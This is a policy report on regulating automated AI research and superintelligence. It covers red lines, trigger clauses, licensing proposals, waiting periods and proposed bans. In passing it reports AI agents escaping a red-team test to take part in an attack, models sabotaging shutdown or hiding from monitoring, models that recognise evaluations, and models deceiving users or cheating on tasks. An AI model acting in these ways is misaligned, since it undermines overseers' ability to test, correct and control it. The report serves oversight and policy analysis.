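*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were divided on whether to set red lines for it, meaning limits that should lead to a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

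Their first objection was that a precise line misses the real danger. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A regulator can measure a benchmark score, but a model might pass the benchmark without being able to improve itself, or fail it and still be able to. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is hard to measure.

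Anthropic's policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. Version 3.0 sets a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8 times, uses a different baseline. Even if the two were comparable, the estimate would not show whether the company had crossed the threshold, because the range extends both below and above 2.

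Other participants doubted that anyone could check compliance. A researcher at a leading AI company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a worry, because a line that applies too early may block useful work and one that applies too late is useless. One participant expected that any threshold chosen now would look silly in hindsight.

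Several of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Reports would let governments adapt as they learn, but officials would still have to decide what is dangerous. If they can't tell from the evidence whether a model has crossed a red line, they will also struggle to decide what to do about a worrying report. A former researcher at a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A red line at least settles the response before any company has a valuable model to lose.

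The study is better evidence of the range of objections than of how common they are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, most of whom didn't take part, and found some participants through personal contacts. The interviews also took place before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which might have changed some researchers' views.

### Writing the trigger into law

A company couldn't rewrite a trigger set in law, whereas California's SB 53 lets it rewrite its own framework. Anthropic meets its legal duties with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". If that's right, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break California's law.

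A law would also bind competitors in the same country, which would weaken Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, though foreign competitors would remain a problem.

But laws are hard to correct. Karnofsky warns that each amendment is a new political fight, and in 2024 he thought it was probably too early to require companies to follow specific if-then commitments. He suggested government institutes with limited powers, guidance for courts on lawsuits over AI harm, and laws that require outside audits but leave the details to companies. These options avoid writing a bad threshold into law, but none guarantees that a dangerous model will be stopped.

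Legislators could reduce the problem by defining the danger and the response in law and letting a regulator update the tests. They can't put off defining the danger. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) suggested that national AI safety institutes should decide which abilities are too close to loss of control. A commenter objected that this left the crucial details unresolved.

For the cyber example, the central clause might look like this:

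> If a covered model breaks into a computer system without permission, or if its developer cannot show that the model lacks the listed hacking abilities, the developer must suspend the model's training and its use with software tools within 24 hours. The suspension lasts until the regulator confirms that the listed safeguards work.

The words "cannot show" put the burden of proof on the developer. In the invented test, the developer would have to act after 6 break-ins instead of 15. The clause covers training and internal use because a model can be dangerous before its release. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

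An actual break-in also triggers the clause, because an incident is usually easier to recognise than an ability. At least three of the 2026 decisions followed incidents. Like reporting deadlines that start at discovery, this trigger would work only if companies also had to keep and search their logs.

Several other provisions would matter:

- Independent testers need access to the model and its records, so that the regulator doesn't have to accept the developer's own results.
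- A change that loosens a threshold should take effect only after several months, and never for a model that is already under suspension.
- The penalty should grow with the developer's revenue, and a court should be able to order an immediate stop.
- The developer needs a quick appeal, because a false alarm could cost it months of work.

The regulator would need enough staff to review the safeguards quickly, or a short suspension could become a long one. An automatic end date would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it would also let a dangerous model restart before anyone had finished checking it. One compromise would be to let training resume in a sealed environment after, say, 60 days, but keep the ban on using the model with tools until the regulator has decided.

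## Licensing and the power to block a model

A law with a trigger lets a developer carry on until a stated danger appears, while licensing makes it wait for approval. A power to block lies between the two, because the developer may go ahead unless an official or a judge stops it.

A government could require approval at three points. Before training, there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the developer's plans, such as how it will protect the weights. Before internal use, they could test the finished model while few people have access to it. Before release, they would have the most evidence, but the developer might already have used the model for months. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents never reached the release stage.

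### What the American proposals would do

Most American proposals still focus on the release of models. The one closest to full licensing is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations could release them only after taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

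In June 2026, Amodei called for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration that would let the government block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which gives the details, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the spending test would include a laboratory that spends heavily on research but sells nothing. An independent evaluator would review each developer's assessment of four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

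The comparison with aviation is loose, because a developer wouldn't need a certificate before releasing a model. An agency could step in if the developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency couldn't intervene because an official thought a competent evaluator had reached the wrong conclusion.

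OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assigns the main test to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once CAISI has enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

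In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded. She suggests that a missed deadline could instead lead to a limited extension. The extension would help CAISI finish its work, but the developer could still ignore the result.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make large developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it has no test before release. The incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million in damage. Defying an order could cost $20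 million a day, almost seven times New York's largest fine for a repeat violation.

The bill also has the clearest appeal process. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, and the developer can separately ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover that attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. It would be safer for the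 bill to state explicitly that the exclusion ends when agents escape.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if a disaster were foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to be on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic (over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension.

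| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | After a violation or a finding of significant risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, plus certified assessors | Nobody | |
| Lieu's bill, July | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When a catastrophic risk is imminent |
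| Amodei's principles, November | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | An agency, by extending a waiting period | Before a new model helps to build its successors |

Anthropic's June framework lists automated AI research as one of four risks, but the October draft doesn't include it among the grounds for stopping a model. A model about to take over building its successor could therefore stay in use until a judge agreed that it also posed one of the other dangers. The requirement that a danger be "imminent" is another obstacle, because by the time a loss of control is clearly imminent, it may be too late to prevent.

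The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft seems to fall short of that, so people who compare Anthropic's essays with its lobbying have grounds for complaint. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the text an early, private draft, and it may reflect what Anthropic thinks Congress would pass.

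Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other leading developers had gone, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

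### The June suspension

The American government has already taken two models off the market without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred every foreign national from accessing them, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

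Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

This is some evidence against the worry that officials who can stop a model never will. But the order didn't fit the danger. If criminals could trick the models into helping with an attack, American criminals were as dangerous as foreign ones, yet the order allowed Americans access. It also left Anthropic free to train new models and to let its American staff keep using these two for research.

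Anthropic had no published standard showing in advance what its models had to achieve. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the June order's legal basis, and a legal technology company sued (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When Commerce lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the June order was a safety decision or part of a feud.

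Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Its October draft would probably prevent a repeat, because Commerce would have to go to a judge and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also take away the fastest power the government has shown it can use. Anthropic's June framework includes a better compromise for short timelines, in which an emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

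### Can anyone judge which models are dangerous?

The value of a licence depends on how well officials can judge whether a model is safe. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Some critics conclude that officials shouldn't approve models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

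As an invented example, suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 70% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. A regulator that blocks every flagged model stops an average of 3.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. About 1.9% of the models it approves are dangerous, compared with 5% of all new models. That could be well worth it if a dangerous model might kill thousands of people, even though most of the blocked models are safe.

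If models learn to recognise the test and it flags only 20% of the dangerous ones, the same rate as for safe ones, the result doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. A licence could then do harm by giving customers and officials unfounded reassurance. So the objection is decisive only if the tests are close to useless, and their usefulness depends on which danger they test for. Testers can watch whether a model breaks into a realistic network, but they have no comparable way to find out whether it would accept correction once it was more capable than its supervisors.

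A law could therefore make a model's release depend on tests of its hacking ability, and rely on general precautions against loss of control. These might include constant monitoring and a minimum wait before the developer uses a new model for its own research.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies improve the evidence by taking in outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, these embedded evaluators would check safety practices, investigate and report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also take in such evaluators. Amodei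 wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Embedded evaluators can compare a model's test results with its ordinary work, and can see the model before anyone proposes to release it. They currently work inside companies by invitation and can't order a company to stop. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

Evaluators would be more useful if they had a duty to tell the government what they find. Anthropic's October draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. If evaluators inside OpenAI had been under a similar duty to report serious alarms, officials could have heard about the June 27 alarm by June 30, which was 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

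The October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June framework suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Random assignment would remove most of the incentive to please a particular client, and Congress could add it to the draft without creating a new institution.

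### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

A waiting period relies much less on anyone's judgement of danger. Amodei wants Congress to stop developers from using a new frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

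A 90-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 90 days. The company's researchers keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

```
delay = wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)
```

If the new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 18 days and a 14-day wait delays it by about 3. If it doubles the speed of research, the delays are 45 days and 7 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, they are 81 days and about 13. The wait therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to AI research, and more as self-improvement gets stronger. That makes it attractive to a government that is unsure about timelines.

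Today's delays would probably be near the low end. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic covers AI's whole contribution, which built up over several models.

The effect on the overall pace also depends on how often new models arrive. This table assumes that each model doubles the speed of research compared with the one before:

| Time between models without a wait | Added by 14 days | Added by 60 days | Added by 90 days |
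|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7 days (4%) | 30 days (17%) | 45 days (25%) |
| 90 days | 7 days (8%) | 30 days (33%) | 45 days (50%) |
| 45 days | 7 days (16%) | 30 days (67%) | 45 days (100%) |

With 45 days between models and a 90-day wait, the company would finish the next model just as the wait ended, so the newest model would have contributed nothing to it. In the table, research takes up all the time between models. In practice, training runs take up part of that time, and a faster researcher can't always shorten them, so the true delays would be smaller.

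People who expect very fast self-improvement can reasonably object that even a 90-day wait is too short. A company could still use each model to help build its successor about four times a year. If each step doubled the speed of research, the company would be working 16 times as fast after four steps. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 steps a year, so it would hardly limit the process.

How long a waiting period must be to study a new model depends on the danger. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A 14-day wait would have ended before that confirmation, while a 60-day wait would have left five weeks to respond. Even a 90-day wait is too short for a six-month laboratory study of biological risks.

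The wait also doesn't stop people from misusing a model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's version exempts safety research and applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company could make a series of small upgrades and claim that none of them did. Unless a law also covered unfinished versions, a developer could use a model before its training officially ended. Inspectors would need records of which model did which work, and those are harder to check than a date.

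If officials could extend the wait, it would work much more like a licence. They could keep a dangerous model out of the research that most worries people with short timelines, while the other proposals focus on release or past incidents. But officials would again have to judge how dangerous the model was, and the wait would run out if an overworked agency did nothing. A law could reduce this problem by ending the wait only after an embedded evaluator confirms that the stated safeguards are working.

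A company that waits alone may also fall behind. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the table, two rounds of a 90-day wait would set a company back 90 days, which could be its whole lead. If a law made every American developer wait, their order would stay roughly the same.

### Regulatory capture

Opponents of licensing often predict regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote in response to Amodei's November essay that the plan "is Skynet with a press office", referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and that leading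 companies with large legal teams would write rules that keep others out.

Most startups would be well below the thresholds, so the rules wouldn't apply to them. But a growing company that reached a threshold would have to pay for audits and evaluations that its larger competitors already knew how to handle. Khan compares this to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. A government could pay for a company's first evaluation, which would cost little compared with training such a model.

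Capture could also make the rules too weak. Khan thinks the tests offer the most lasting influence, because whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop these measurements with the developers and rely partly on data they supply. CAISI would also need to hire people who had worked at the companies and might want to go back.

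Both kinds of capture are plausible, but they call for different remedies. If large companies use the rules to exclude competitors, the rules should be simpler and cheaper to follow. If the companies weaken the tests, the government needs more of its own expertise. Khan recommends that the public agency publish its methods and have the final say over them, and that it require staff to wait before moving between the agency and the industry. These precautions would make capture less likely, though a small field where everyone knows each other will always be vulnerable to it.

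### Could a licensing body be ready in two years?

Congress would first have to create the power to license or block a model. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to act on AI, though it isn't yet clear how. Lieu wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January.

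The proposals set short deadlines for getting started. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to begin testing, Lieu's bill gives Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, and Anthropic's framework gives developers six months to hire an evaluator. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks suggests that such deadlines can slip. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

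The agency wouldn't need a large staff. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each review takes 60 days. About five reviews would then be under way at any time. With 15 specialists on each, the agency would need 75 people, whose pay would total $37.5 million a year at $500,000 each. Khan estimates that the draft bill behind the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks the harder problem is attracting the few people who can do this work, because the companies pay so much more.

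Queues could form quickly if every upgrade needed a full review. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks ending November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. If it kept up that pace and each review took 60 days, Google alone would have about seven models waiting for a decision at any time. The law would have to separate minor upgrades from major ones, and companies would have a strong incentive to call their upgrades minor.

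Khan suggests that government staff could do the assessments, at least while there are only about five leading developers. That would probably be faster than building an industry of certified private assessors, and government staff wouldn't depend on the developers they assess for their income. OpenAI's blueprint would create such an industry, while Anthropic's June framework treats government evaluators as an eventual addition.

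Within two years, a government could probably set up a small body that tests models for hacking ability, enforces waiting periods and can seek urgent court orders. That body is much less likely to be able to certify that a highly capable model will stay under control, because nobody yet knows how to do that. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, even the small body would have to start with people who already do this work at CAISI, METR and similar organisations. The law itself would have to set the waiting period, so that it could take effect before the body had written its rules.

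Congress could also leave the country with less protection than it has now. Khan warns that it might override the state laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them are still years away. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal agency has shown that its replacement works.

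## Pausing or banning superintelligence

Licensing lets development continue whenever officials are satisfied that a model is safe. People who want a halt think nobody can yet give that assurance about superintelligence, so officials would have no sound basis for approving it. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI developers may build superintelligence within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe, and nobody is on course to find out in time.
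3. If it escaped human control, people couldn't undo the harm.
4. A policy that lets development continue is therefore inadequate, however well it informs the government.

### Which steps carry the weight

The fullest version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. For the first step, they cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think such AI could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years.

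Common Dreams quotes both sides of this dispute. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", while the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk of that and worries about the people who control AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which would also leave much more time.

The timing of superintelligence matters less than it seems for a ban on superintelligence alone, because if nobody can build such a system for 40 years, the ban has few downsides in the meantime. Timing matters much more for a pause on today's most advanced models, which has downsides from the first day.

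For the second step, Scher and colleagues point out that an AI model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can edit those numbers to give the model a chosen goal. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. Harder problems may appear only when a system is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

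AI companies dispute this step most directly. OpenAI has described an approach in which limits on AI's intelligence rise gradually as safety techniques improve, which assumes that the techniques will improve enough. Scher and colleagues don't claim to prove that they won't, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, though most respondents put the chance lower.

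The disagreement over the third step is about whether a loss of control would cause extinction. Few people would dispute that extinction is irreversible. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive the other dangers they list, including mass unemployment, AI-assisted attacks and wars over AI.

The argument depends most on its second step. If developers can learn to control each model before they build the next, licensing or a slower pace may be enough. But if the decisive failure comes without a useful warning, officials could read every report and still approve the model that causes it.

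The invented regret table shows the difference this makes. Suppose a halt leaves a loss of 10 under short timelines and 45 under long ones, while licensing leaves losses of 40 and 15. The halt is then the best policy only if the chance of short timelines is above 50%. Now suppose officials can't recognise the danger, so licensing and standing authority each leave a loss of 90 under short timelines. Standing authority becomes the closest alternative to the halt because it leaves a loss of only 3 under long timelines. The halt is better than standing authority when the chance of short timelines is above about 34%.

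The four steps assume that the halt works. If it has a one-in-three chance of failing and leaving the full loss of 100, its average loss in the first version rises from 10 to 40. That is no better than licensing, and the halt leads to a larger loss than licensing if timelines are long.

### What the proposals would forbid

An October 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree.

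Later proposals are more detailed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has one in the British Parliament. MIRI has drafted an international agreement, and *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, is a plan for a long delay.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Definition of superintelligence | How officials would detect violations | When it ends |
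|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | None in the call itself | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, plus a pause on models above 10^25 operations | Exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A new department monitors frontier models at every stage | The ban is permanent, and the pause ends when the department has staff and rules |
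| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state's authorities | Suppliers of computing power keep records and report suspicions | No end date in the prohibition |
| MIRI's agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Inspectors track AI chips and monitor their use | When development is safe, possibly after decades |
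| *AI 2040* | Developing superintelligence faster than an agreed pace | | Open research and a verified deal between the United States and China | Around 2040 |

#### The Sanders–Casar bill

The American bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that during the pause, nobody could train, modify, fine-tune or release a model above the computing threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year.

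The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts unfilled, or shorten it by appointing a secretary who would write weak rules quickly. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before release. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison.

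The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Current models already deceive people sometimes, so a strict reading of the deception criterion could cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

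#### Sobel's bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, wrote the British bill. The published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, so an official would not have to compare the system's intelligence with a person's.

The draft also covers what it calls precursors, meaning things that bring superintelligence closer:

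- Resources, starting with computing power. Suppliers chosen by the government would record who uses it, how much and for what purpose.
- Skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for instance by filtering training data.
- Accelerants, starting with automated AI research.

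Suppose a company in London deliberately trains a model to get better at breaking into networks by itself. On a plain reading of the draft, the company commits the main offence even if the model is far from superintelligence, because the draft treats such training as helping to develop superintelligence. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the model's destruction. These rules could stop much of the work on new frontier models in Britain.

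The ban on automated research has a looser test, which allows AI to do the research if a person has approved its goals and methods before each important stage. For hacking and the other skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The research test has no such wording, so a researcher might keep the work legal by approving every stage without reading the plans.

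#### MIRI's agreement

MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22. The cap would make a forbidden training run very slow, but it would do little to stop someone from doing a smaller run without approval.

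Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, because a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model within the computing limit. They believe the agreement would have prevented superintelligence if governments had adopted it when it was written, and warn that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

#### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project proposes slowing the development of superintelligence rather than permanently banning it. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. Under this plan, companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, with their research open to outsiders.

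Miotti, who runs ControlAI, writes that slowing down "would do nothing" about the risk of extinction, which seems too strong. The halt MIRI proposes is also meant to give safety researchers more time, and a slowdown would give them some. The underlying disagreement is whether researchers can learn enough by studying gradually stronger systems, or whether even careful development would produce a fatal one before they knew how to control it.

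### Can a law define superintelligence?

The commentator Sam Raus objects that there is no technical, scientific or legal test for when a model has become superintelligent. He would enforce existing laws against harmful things AI systems do, such as hacking and fraud.

Definitions of superintelligence vary. A September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some existing chatbots arguably do that. By September 23, the sponsors had changed the definition to AI that exceeds humans across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses a third definition, which includes long periods of autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket.

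Advocates can reply that before reaching superintelligence, a developer would usually reach a measurable limit, such as 10^25 operations or a marked improvement in hacking. An inspector can check for those without deciding where superintelligence begins. This answers the legal objection well, but it weakens the political case. Miotti presents a ban as leaving AI in general alone, but a law stops more ordinary AI development as it relies more on these precursors.

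The definition based on defeating the state has a different weakness, which is that nobody could safely run a full test of whether a system can overcome the army. Without the precursor rules, officials might get proof only when it was too late to act. Raus's alternative also risks acting too late, because a court can punish a company for hacking after the fact but can't reverse human extinction.

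### What accumulates during a pause

A pause on training doesn't stop people from making more chips or finding better training methods. When it ends, developers could use both at once, and AI might advance in one sudden jump instead of several smaller steps. Researchers often call this an overhang.

Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every year and better methods make each chip three times as productive every year. After a three-year pause, developers could train a model with 8 × 27 = 216 times the effective computing power of the last one. If governments froze the stock of chips and limited research so that methods improved by only half each year, the figure would be about 3.4 times. (These growth rates are invented.)

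The Sanders–Casar pause seems exposed to this problem because it applies to large models, not to chips or small experiments. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would slow the growth in chips. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that keeps the moratorium in place until a later law expressly ends it. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes such a moratorium as unilateral disarmament, although ControlAI wants each country to ban superintelligence without waiting for others.

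MIRI's research limits are the most complete response to an overhang, but new chips would still accumulate in monitored facilities, and their owners could use them all if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* would reduce the overhang by letting development continue slowly, but this would bring developers closer to dangerous systems. An overhang is a serious reason to plan how a pause ends, but a weaker reason to reject one, since researchers could use the time to work on safety.

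### Who would hold the power?

Enforcing a pause or ban requires people to inspect chips, decide which research is illegal and prosecute violators. MIRI's agreement would give the main decisions to a council that starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some authoritarian risk, but expect less of it than if the race continued. They have a point, because a government or company that controlled a superintelligence would have much more power than the inspectors. But if superintelligence is decades away, people would be accepting the inspectors' power even though no threat was imminent.

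Sobel's bill has some useful limits. Its prohibitions bind the Crown, so the government couldn't secretly build what it forbade companies to build. Ministers would have to publish their reasons for the precautions they require and review them at least every six months. Adding new skills to the list would need Parliament's approval. Even so, allowing life sentences for conduct that ministers partly define in regulations would give any government a lot of power.

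### Delayed benefits and lost support

A halt could also delay medical treatments, cleaner energy and better defences against hackers. Casar answers that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and MIRI's agreement would let people keep using current models. That would preserve the benefits today's systems can provide, but not a cure that only a stronger system would have found. Under an agreement lasting decades, many people might die waiting for such a cure. Scher and colleagues accept this harm in order to avoid a greater danger.

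A pause that comes too early might also use up public patience. If nothing terrible happens, voters can't tell whether the pause prevented a disaster or there was never any danger, and they may refuse a second pause when it is needed more. Even some sympathetic groups hesitate. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach".

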